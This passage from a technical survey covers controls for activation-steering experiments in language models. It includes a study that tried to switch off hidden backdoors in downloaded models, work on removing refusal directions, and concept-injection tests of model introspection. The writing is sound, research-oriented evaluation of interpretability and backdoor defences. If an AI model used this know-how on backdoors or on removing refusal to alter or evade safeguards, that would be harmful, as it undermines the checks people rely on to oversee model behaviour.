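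It is usually simpler to choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another, as when choosing a feature. The researcher then tests only one combination on the second set, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies. The two sets must contain different prompts, not just different answers to the same prompts. A researcher who chooses another layer after seeing the second result needs a third set to test it.

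Hundia and colleagues followed this procedure, using 50 multiple-choice questions for choosing and another 50 for reporting. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so small differences between layers could easily be due to chance. Using $d'$ to narrow the search also reduces the multiple-testing problem, because $d'$ is calculated without the steered outputs. With 15 combinations instead of 75, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 98% to 54%, which is still too high to skip the second set of questions.

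Separating the two sets doesn't always change which layer is best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared layers by how well a direction in each one detected concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment. It first chose and scored the directions on the same data. When it chose them on one half and scored them on the other, the best layer stayed the same in all but one case, where two layers differed by only 0.002 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Differences between layers in steering results are often noisier than this, so the choice of layer may be less stable.

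Researchers should also publish the results for every layer and strength they tried. Similar results across a broad range of settings suggest that the effect doesn't depend on one lucky choice, while a single high score surrounded by failures needs another test. Full results also help anyone reproducing the work who has an SAE for only one of the layers and needs to know what to expect there.

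## Controls for spurious effects

A steering effect can replicate on new prompts and still be unrelated to the intended concept. The model might respond the same way to any change to its activations of the same size, or steering might have damaged the model in a way that resembles the target behaviour. The table lists a control that can rule out each explanation.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
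| The prompts produce the behaviour anyway | The same prompts without steering |
| Any push would do it | Random directions of equal length |
| Any feature in the SAE would do it | Randomly chosen features |
| Steering only damaged the model | Random directions strong enough to cause as much damage |
| The vector picked up something else from its training examples | Vectors built from shuffled labels, and tests that separate the concept from its likely confounds |
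| An instruction would work as well | A prompt asking for the behaviour |

The prompting baseline, which Louapre used for the Eiffel Tower, tests only whether steering is useful, while the other controls test whether the chosen direction caused the effect, and for the intended reason. A prompt can also be used to check the measure. If the measured rate stays low even when the prompt explicitly asks for the behaviour, the measure probably can't detect the behaviour.

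### A worked example with 20 random directions

To make a random direction, a researcher draws one number per dimension from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the steering vector. The lengths have to match because a direction's effect can change with its length, as it did for Hewitt's four-task vector. The researcher then adds the random direction at the same layer and on the same tokens as the steering vector. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.016 of zero ($1/\sqrt{4096}$).

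Suppose a model shows the target behaviour in 5% of its answers without steering and 30% with steering. Steering with 20 random directions of the same length instead gives an average rate of 22%, with a standard deviation of 6 points across directions.

Steering raised the rate by 25 points, but random directions raised it by 17 on average, so about two-thirds of the gain is not specific to the steering vector. The steering vector's gain was 8 points above the random average, or only 1.3 standard deviations. If the random rates follow a normal distribution, about 9% of random directions would do at least as well, or about two of the 20 random directions.

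A rank test makes no assumption about the distribution. If $k$ of $B$ random directions do at least as well as the steering vector, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With $k = 2$ and $B = 20$, $p$ is 0.14. If the steering vector had beaten all 20 random directions, $p$ would be 1/21, or 0.048, barely below the 5% threshold. Reaching 1% requires at least 99 random directions.

The right comparison for the 8 points is the standard deviation of the individual random directions, which is 6, because the steering vector has to stand out from those individual directions. The standard error of the random average is only 1.3 points ($6/\sqrt{20}$), so comparing the 8 points with it would make the result look overwhelming, but it measures only how precisely the researcher knows the average random effect.

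Some of the spread in effects across random directions may be noise. If the researcher tested each direction on 100 answers, sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 4 points, even if every random direction had the same true effect. Using more answers per direction would reduce this noise and might make the steering vector easier to distinguish from the random directions.

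The controls also need to be selected by the same search as the steering vector. If the researcher picked the vector as the best of 30 candidates, it should be compared with the best of 30 random directions, which would average about 34% in this example. The vector that had seemed successful would then be slightly worse than its control.

### Random features

Outperforming random directions is a fairly easy test because most of them don't correspond to any particular feature. SAE directions are learned from the model's own activations, so later layers are more likely to respond to them. Steering with an Eiffel Tower feature might change a model's tone more than every random direction does, but no more than steering with features for tax law or gardening.

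The persona features that Vetter and colleagues studied passed this test, but features can fail it when many kinds of disturbance affect the behaviour. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random directions and SAE features for harmless topics can both change how likely a chat model is to refuse harmful requests.

Random control features should be active about as often as the chosen feature, since a feature that is active on nearly every token may behave very differently from one that represents a landmark. Researchers who steer with neurons can likewise use random neurons from the same layer as controls.

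### Damage that looks like the target behaviour

Damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for some effects. A damaged model may repeat itself or answer the wrong question, but it won't start describing the Eiffel Tower. Damage is a much more likely explanation for an increase in factual errors or the loss of a behaviour that the model normally shows.

The most direct control is to strengthen random directions until they reduce coherence as much as the steering vector does, and then compare the target behaviour. Some researchers instead match the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities. They measure it on neutral prompts, $x$, that have nothing to do with the target behaviour:

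$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

KL divergence is easy to compute and needs no judge. But it rises with harmless changes of wording as well as with gibberish, so two directions with the same KL divergence may damage the text to different degrees.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering vectors with controls on four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors, made by subtraction, covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. Raj measured each behaviour by the probability that the model gave the matching answer to two-choice questions. The steering vectors moved this probability by an average of 12.4 points in the intended direction. Random directions of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels and KL-matched random directions each changed it by close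 to zero on average.

Those near-zero averages could hide a generic effect of random pushes. Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour, and counted any shift in the intended direction as positive. If every random push made a model more sycophantic, the shift would count as positive when the aim was to increase sycophancy and negative when the aim was to reduce it, and the two would cancel out. Separate averages for each direction would reveal such an effect.

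Reversing the vector is another way to check for damage. If adding a vector strengthens a behaviour because of the concept it represents, subtracting it should weaken the behaviour, whereas damage will often have the same effect either way. Raj also tested written answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, which an LLM judge scored from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
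|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The sycophancy vector passes the reversal test. The hallucination vector made the models hallucinate slightly more whether it was added or subtracted, as expected if steering just made their answers worse. On the two-choice questions alone, this vector would have appeared to work. The reversal test is less useful for rare behaviours, because the rate of a behaviour that occurs in 5% of unsteered answers can fall by at most five percentage points.

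Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower scores by no more than 3 points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, on science and common sense. Even so, the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and their accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell by about 10 points. The maths result is imprecise because each test had only 64 questions. Only 14 of the 56 individual falls were statistically clear. Raj left out 12 of the 288 comparisons of written answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, because at least one answer in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

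### Confounds in the training examples

A shuffled-label control tests whether the effect of a steering vector made by subtraction depends on the concept. The researcher flips a coin for each pair of examples, swaps the two labels on heads, and recomputes the vector. The control uses the same texts and format as the original, but its labels are random. If it steers as well as the original, the concept probably contributed little to the effect.

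Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound that always goes with the label. If every angry example is also short, shuffling breaks the labels' link to both anger and length, so the original vector would outperform the shuffled ones even if it represented only length.

Answer letters are a common source of spurious effects. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. In the training questions, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector that steers towards "expected" on these questions might therefore represent the idea of an expected action or just the letter C.

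To find out which, they kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. The table shows how far steering shifted the answers, in log probability, towards the original letter and towards the intended meaning. The figures are averages over four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the letter | Shift towards the meaning |
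|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The original letter assignment cannot show whether steering moves the models toward a letter or toward its meaning. Under every other assignment, the answers followed the letter more than the meaning, and in two cases steering pushed the models away from the intended meaning. The vectors would easily have passed a random-direction control, since the figures already exclude the effect of steering in random directions.

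On a different set of questions, about whether actions are good or bad, the effect followed the meaning of the answer more than its letter. For the taboo questions, the letter effect appeared mainly in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers mostly describe the next token. Randomising the letters when building the vector, as Tan and colleagues did, removes most of the confound. When the answers are "yes" and "no", the researcher also needs to check for a general shift towards "yes".

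A similar confound can appear when a researcher subtracts a model's activations on wrong answers from its activations on right ones to look for a direction for good reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines this on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If most of the model's mistakes are on questions with one particular answer, the resulting vector will mainly represent a preference for the other answer. The paper suggests balancing the examples the model got right and wrong so that both sets have the same mix of correct answers.

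The comparison text can also affect the vector. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) built vectors for mathematical concepts by comparing them with a single collection of general mathematics. At high strength, 94% of the words the model produced were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". Random directions did not do this, so a random control would have suggested, correctly, that the vectors were special, but it would not have shown that they were adding the style of a proof at that strength.

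A more demanding control compares the concept with a closely related one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires a vector for Paris to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo to do the opposite, and random directions to do neither. A "Paris" vector that actually represents capital cities would fail this test because it would promote both sets of words. The test works only if the researcher can think of the right alternative concept.

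### SteerCheck

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026) is the most thorough test of the controls themselves. Luo, Liang and Xuan sought to establish what they call attribution specificity, meaning evidence that the labelled direction caused a change in behaviour and that a comparable intervention would not have caused the same change. They set their pass thresholds in advance and kept the failed runs in the record.

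Their main test used a vector against sycophancy in layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They measured its effect on 128 two-choice questions as the change in the difference between the two answers' logits. They then compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds, all adjusted to have about the same KL divergence on neutral prompts:

- Random directions could point anywhere in activation space.
- Subspace directions were random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
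- Shuffled directions came from the original examples with randomly swapped labels.

The steering vector raised the score by 4.23. The first column of figures shows how widely the controls' cosine similarities with the steering vector varied.

| Control | Standard deviation of cosine | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
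| Subspace | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

At the required 1% level, the vector passed against the random and subspace directions but narrowly failed against the shuffled ones ($p = 0.016$). Luo and colleagues then found that the four shuffled directions that had beaten it were all similar to the steering vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

Alignment leakage occurs when a shuffled-label control vector retains part of the original direction. In an extreme case, the differences between the paired examples all lie along a single line. Swapping some labels reverses some of the differences, but their average still lies on that line. Once the researcher rescales it, the shuffled vector is identical to the original or exactly opposite.

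Real differences are less uniform. If $\Delta_j$ is the difference for pair $j$ and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, the standard deviation of the shuffled directions' cosines is about

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (\Delta_j \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}})^2}{\sum_j \lVert \Delta_j \rVert^2}}.$$

The formula gave 0.61 for the main test, close to the measured 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the number of pairs cancels out. Across 21 combinations of dataset, layer and Qwen model, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Leakage will also tend to be worst for the best vectors, because $L$ is high when the differences agree in direction, and Braun found that vectors built from such differences steer most reliably.

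Leakage also affects how to interpret the average effect of shuffled vectors. A shuffled vector is as likely to point with the steering vector as against it, so the average effect can be close to zero even if individual vectors steer strongly. A study should therefore also report the spread of the effects and the shuffled vectors' cosines with the steering vector.

A narrow failure against shuffled labels is weak evidence that an effect is spurious. In Qwen, reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90, almost the opposite of the original effect, so the direction mattered. But directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector still had 73% of its effect on average, compared with 26% for the random directions. These results support the claim that something in this region of activation space affects sycophancy, but they don't identify the exact direction, and they come from one behaviour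 at one layer of one model.

The vector failed another part of the test more clearly. Luo and colleagues also required its effect on the worst-affected questions to be better than the controls', to guard against the wide variation across prompts that other studies have found. On the seventh-worst of the 128 questions, the score fell by 1.5, no better than under the three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues treat this failure as inconclusive because they don't know how often a good vector would pass this requirement.

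A vector for continuing English text in French was used to check that the whole test could be passed. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held up under a conservative check that allowed for a slight violation of the assumption behind label shuffling, so they are not very secure.

### Sycophancy or contradiction?

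A test can measure the wrong thing, and controls on the direction can't detect this. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy should make a model correct users when they are wrong without making it contradict them when they are right. Luo and colleagues tested this on 64 facts, writing two prompts for each fact, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They ran the test on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways.

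In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong. A study with only those prompts would have counted all four as successes. In three of the four, steering also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models more likely to disagree with the user, regardless of whether the user was right.

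The results differed for written answers, which three people rated. In DeepSeek, the share with the correct fact rose by 17 points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right, which looks like real correction. In Qwen, the share changed by 2 points when the user was wrong and did not change when the user was right. Nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so these results apply only to the beginning of a reply. An LLM judge could not replace the human raters because its overall macro-F1 against their labels was 0.56, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required.

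When the main test was repeated with 1,024 new factual claims, the score moved reliably in the intended direction only in Qwen. Accuracy did not reliably improve in Qwen, DeepSeek or Gemma 3 27B, even though the Qwen vector had comfortably beaten 320 random directions.

### Do random directions change behaviour?

Early work suggested that random directions have little effect. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes vectors trained to cause large changes inside a model. Random vectors of the same length usually left the text unchanged or only reworded it, as Turner and colleagues had also found in 2023. The post suggests that deep networks are robust to noise, so any vector that does change the output must point in a direction the model uses.

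Recent results differ on whether random vectors affect a model's behaviour. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for analogies raised Gemma 2 9B's combined score from about 3.2 to 3.9, while random vectors of equal length left it unchanged. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector reduced the measured behaviour in an OLMo model by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength, though the steering vector had a much larger effect in both directions.

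That experiment used only one random direction, and another could have had the opposite effect. *GEMS* (2026) reports 18 tests with random vectors, each on 50 cases. The share of cases in which the vector raised the probability of the target words ranged from 10% to 76% across tests and averaged about 48%. Individual random vectors clearly affected these probabilities, but not consistently upward or downward, so a researcher who tried just one could have concluded that random vectors promote the target words, suppress them or make no difference.

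Differences in vector length probably explain part of the disagreement. A model's behavior may change only when the added vector is long enough, and random vectors had a clear effect in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* at the higher strengths. A random vector usually changes the output less than a steering vector of equal length, so matching their KL divergence requires a longer random vector. This may be why Luo and colleagues found that random directions had a quarter of the steering vector's effect.

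The choice of layer could matter too. The early work applied its trained vectors at an early layer, so many later layers could dampen the effect of a random vector.

The apparent effect of a random push could also depend on how it is measured. The early reports looked for interesting changes in the text and didn't count rewording, but the same push could shift an answer's logit or change a borderline answer from "no" to "yes". The gap between a concept's direction and random ones also varies widely by task, even within one study. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared the drop in accuracy from pushing along a concept's direction with the drop from pushing along 20 random ones. The concept's direction had 10.8 times as much effect on an artificial task, 2.7 times on movie-review sentiment, and only 1.3 times on judging whether one sentence follows from another. These ratios are, if anything,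 too high, because they divide the largest effect of the concept's direction by the average effect of the random ones.

A study can't reuse a random control from earlier work. Someone who steers Llama with a vector at half the activation norm needs random vectors with that same norm, added at the same layer and scored by the same measure. A researcher could find out how much each factor contributes by varying norm, layer and measure separately on one open model.

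### Ghost Hunt

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Someone who downloads a modified open-weight model from a stranger has no easy way to tell whether it has one. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attempt to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 such models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

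The steering direction came from earlier work at Anthropic, which had used simple probes to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. It was derived from six questions and required no knowledge of the trigger, so it would have been very practical if it had worked for steering, but it did no better than random directions. The experiments on features and layers also showed that a direction can detect a behaviour well without controlling it.

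No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Without the random control, the results could still have looked like a partial success. Switching a behaviour off is easier than creating one, because a strong enough intervention in almost any direction can disrupt it.

Harabor and colleagues also built a direction from the trigger itself, and it worked better than the probe direction. This makes the null result for the probe direction more convincing, since it suggests that steering could affect these backdoors if the direction was right. Someone who has just downloaded a model couldn't use this method, because they wouldn't know the trigger.

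Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. If researchers had relied on those benchmarks here, they might have concluded that steering had removed a backdoor without harming the model, when it had also ruined the model's writing.

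## A test case: can a model notice a concept injected into it?

Steering usually counts as successful when the model writes about the concept, such as when a vector for bread makes it write about bread. Concept injection tests whether the model can also notice the injected concept. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations, adds a concept's steering vector, and asks whether the model notices anything. If the model first says that it notices an injected thought and then says the thought is about bread, it might be reporting on its own internal state.

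This test involves two claims. The first is that models claim to detect an injected thought much more often when there is one. The second is that they do so because they have some access to their own activations, not because the injection makes them more likely to say "yes". These claims need different evidence, so a reproduction can support the first and leave the second open. In these studies, "detection" means only that the model's answer claims an injected thought.

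### Lindsey's experiment on Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. To make the vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word, recorded the activations on the last token before its answer, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words.

The main test used 50 such words, including "trumpets", "secrecy" and "milk". In the prompt, a researcher explains that they can inject thoughts into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Lindsey multiplied the vector by 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it to the residual stream at one layer, from just before this question to the end of the answer.

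Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the state affects the description inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
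- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the state as a state before reporting it, and is not just putting an impulse into words.

The last criterion explains why the prompt asks a yes-or-no question. A model that is steered towards love and asked what it is thinking about may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because steering has made that the most likely next word. The word "yes" is not part of the injected concept, so a model that says it has presumably taken an extra step. Lindsey acknowledges that this is indirect evidence and that the experiments do not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

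Another Claude model judged the answers. An answer passed if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and did not name the concept before claiming to detect it. At a strength of 2 and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the production models never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials per setting, so 20% is about ten successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. That interval does not account for the choice of the best setting.

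The other Claude models did worse, and their scores did not closely follow their general ability. Base models often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and none had a success rate above its false-positive rate. Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey also tested several simpler explanations. To check whether the vectors make Claude say "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. To check whether Claude claims a detection because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept, Lindsey used a prompt that also invited Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked less well. At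 a length matching a concept vector at strength 8, they produced 9 detections in 100 trials.

But the explanation in the prompt matters. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

### Two attempts on Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B Instruct is one of the largest open-weight models that outsiders have used for this experiment, and the results of two attempts on it seem to contradict each other.

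An independent researcher got no successes in 400 trials. The researcher injected two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, at five strengths at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through the model. To count as a success, an answer had to immediately claim a detection and name the concept, and remain coherent. At low strengths the text was coherent but didn't mention the concept. At high strengths the model named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100, and at more closely spaced strengths, also produced no successes.

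In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, on Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and found detection at every layer they tested. In Llama, the share of coherent answers that claimed an injected thought ranged from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. The share that also named the right concept ranged from 0.7% at layer 80 to 12.9% at layer 30.

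| | Independent researcher | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Layers | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Precision | FP8 | Not stated |
| Trials | 400 in the main test | 26,272 |
| A success requires | Claim, right concept, immediacy and coherence | Claim of detection |
| Rate is a share of | All trials | Coherent answers |
| Result | 0% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
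| False positives | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

Neither publication reports running the other's procedure, so any explanation of the gap has to be inferred from their published details. There are four obvious candidates.

**Layer.** The null result comes entirely from layers 70 to 100, where Lederman and Mahowald also found little. Their best layer was 24% of the way through the model. The independent researcher chose layer 84 because Lindsey's best layer was about two-thirds of the way through Claude, but copying that relative depth may have led to the wrong layer.

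**Scoring.** It is much easier for a model to claim detection than to meet all four requirements. If the true rate of naming the right concept near layer 84 is 0.7%, the rate Lederman and Mahowald found at layer 80, then 400 coherent answers would contain no successes about 6% of the time, and 200 would contain none about 25% of the time. Many of the 400 answers were not coherent, and the immediacy requirement would exclude still more. The two results therefore hardly conflict around that layer.

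The denominators also differ. If 100 trials produce 20 coherent answers, and five of those claim a detection, the rate is 25% of coherent answers but 5% of all trials. Lederman and Mahowald's judge was also lenient about concepts, accepting answers such as "hamburger" for "food". They kept only the injection strengths at which at least a quarter of the coherent answers at the best layer claimed a detection. This selection makes the peak rate somewhat higher than it would be on fresh trials.

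Two concepts are a small sample when success varies so much from one concept to another. If only 30% of concepts worked in Llama, two randomly chosen ones would both fail about half the time, however many trials the researcher ran on each. Neither "love" nor capital letters was among the 50 words in Lindsey's systematic test. The capital-letters vector comes from a demonstration for which Lindsey picked striking examples.

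**Precision.** FP8 stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which makes it affordable to rent hardware for a 405-billion-parameter model. The rounding could have distorted the activations, and the researcher could not rule this out. It seems the least likely of the four explanations, because the model wrote about love and capital letters at high strengths, which shows that the vectors still carried their concepts.

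Differences in layer and scoring could explain most of the gap by themselves. Applying the stricter rule to Lederman and Mahowald's saved answers would test the effect of scoring without running the model again. Injecting "love" and capital letters at layer 30, in both 8-bit and 16-bit precision, would test the other explanations.

The null result covers 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. If the true success rate for any combination had been 20%, as in Claude, the chance of seeing no successes in its 20 trials would have been about 1%. With a true rate of 5%, it would have been 36%. So Llama does not match Claude's result at the equivalent depth, at least for these two concepts, but the trials could have missed a weaker effect.

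The researcher tentatively concluded that the kind of introspection Lindsey described comes from Anthropic's post-training, perhaps from the character it gives to Claude. That is possible, but the tests did not include any layer before 70, so it is too early to say that Llama lacks the ability.

### Apples, hands and a cow

Lederman and Mahowald's own controls show that their positive result is also weaker than the headline claim. They found almost no general tendency to say "yes" to plain questions with the answer no, like Lindsey's. In each model, steering moved only one question from "no" to a noticeable share of "yes" answers. In Llama, it was whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%), and in Qwen, it was whether the model has a special interest in fruits (22.7%).

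They then used the format of the injection prompt to ask questions whose correct answer was no. In one, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands, says this will happen on half of the trials, and asks whether the model has hands it can feel. Qwen said yes 29% of the time when a concept vector was injected at layer 30 at the highest strength. They also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without steering, but it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers when steered at the same setting.

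Injected vectors therefore make Qwen more willing to accept odd claims when the prompt presents them as experiments. This tendency doesn't show up on plain factual questions, so Lindsey's 20 questions may have missed a similar one in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, in the layers they focused on, Qwen claimed injected thoughts more often than hands or cows. Its detection rate at layer 30 was 53.9%, averaged over strengths. Some of the effect seems specific to the question about injected thoughts, but subtracting the unsteered model's false-positive rate, which was zero, greatly overstates how much.

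In another control, Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered model a conversation with a different model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. The steered model had no evidence of this, yet at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. At other layers it said yes much less often, and an earlier version of the paper presented this difference as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. Lederman and Mahowald later withdrew that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, detection fell too. When they used a short prompt about another model, the difference shrank but often did not disappear.

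When Qwen reported an injected concept but named the wrong one, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's guesses may partly reflect a general bias toward the word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so such a bias doesn't explain Llama's guesses. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

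Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic": the models can tell that something is unusual, but not what it is. On this view, they name the right concept only because the steering vector is still active while they answer and makes the word more likely. Three further experiments support this:

- Ending the steering before the answer began left Qwen's detection rate almost unchanged, but in the middle and later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
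- Making the model say the injected word before the question raised correct identification more than detection. At layer 35 in Qwen, identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 points. Without an injection, the same change caused no false positives.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while right ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.

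The second experiment provides the weakest support, since putting a word in the prompt would help a model name it in almost any task. The first and third results are harder to explain if the model has already identified the concept when it claims a detection. They also affect how to interpret Lindsey's 20%, which requires the model to name the right concept. If ongoing steering supplies the concept, this requirement adds little evidence of introspection, even though it may seem to exclude lucky claims of detection.

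### Llama 3.1 8B: a yes-bias, then something else

Smaller models allow many more trials. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that they might inject a thought into a particular sentence, then asked it to answer YES or NO. Without an injection, the logit for NO was 3.96 higher than the logit for YES. A strong injection at layer 0 moved this gap 3.19 towards YES. Measured against the unsteered gap, 97.3% of these injections counted as detected.

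They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions whose correct answer was no. The gap moved by 3.22, almost exactly as much as before. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection in this model was therefore just a general push towards YES. Even with that push, YES remained the less likely answer on average, since a gap of −3.96 corresponds to a 1.9% probability of YES and a gap of −0.77 to about 32%.

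A general push towards YES can't help a model decide *where* an injection happened, so Hahami and colleagues also showed Llama ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which. Llama was right 88% of the time for injections at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected into two sentences at different strengths, Llama picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader's comment on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a similar test with five sentences, in which accuracy improved with model size.

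These results are strong evidence that the injection leaves a trace the model can use in its answer, but they are less clearly evidence of introspection. Llama's accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond about layer 8 or 10 of 32, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two-thirds of the way through. A vector added at layer 2 changes the representation of a sentence before the model has done much with it, so the effect on later layers may resemble that of a strange sentence in the prompt. This is an inference, but one could test it by replacing a word in one of the ten sentences with an out-of-place one and checking whether the model picks that sentence as the injected one.

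### Models that notice but say no

A model might also detect an injection and still answer "no", possibly because chat models often learn in training to deny having thoughts.

*Latent Introspection* reports evidence that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters can notice an injected concept. The researchers injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and later asked the model about it. The model denied any injection in its sampled answers, but its logits shifted slightly towards "yes". The logit lens, applied to the residual stream, showed a clear signal that faded in the final layers.

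A prompt with accurate information about how a model could introspect raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the prompt had simply made the model more likely to say yes, false positives should have risen much more. According to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by the same researchers, vague, mechanistically incorrect and poetic framings (about resonance and echoes) produced similar shifts. The content of the explanation may therefore not matter, and the model was probably not using it to work out where to look.

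This experiment also provides the best evidence against the claim that detection has no content. When the model chose from a list of nine concepts, its choices contained up to 1.66 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, 52% of the maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The steering had stopped by then, so it could not be pushing the model towards the word directly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept may remain in the stored activations for earlier tokens and make its name more likely, without the model recognising that anyone injected it. The two findings are compatible if models keep information about the concept but it doesn't affect whether they report a detection.

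Lederman and Mahowald found signs of suppression in their larger models too. In trials where Qwen or Llama denied an injection, steering often raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, but this ratio then fell in the late layers. On plain factual questions, steering mostly lowered the ratio.

Researchers traced the circuits involved and found some features that carry evidence of the injection and gate features that control whether that evidence reaches the output. Suppressing the gate features increased detection. Removing the directions that the model uses to refuse requests also raised detection, from 10.8% to 63.8%, but increased false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector improved detection by 75% on concepts absent from the training data, without increasing false positives.

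The false positives rose far less than the detections, so removing refusal did more than make the model agree with whatever the prompt suggested. But the false-positive trials had no injection, and answers to the cow question show that injection makes some models accept false claims. A better control would be to ask the hands and cow questions with refusal removed and a vector injected. If those rates also rose by 50 points, the circuit might control whether the model accepts unusual claims rather than whether it reports on its own state.

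### The entropy account

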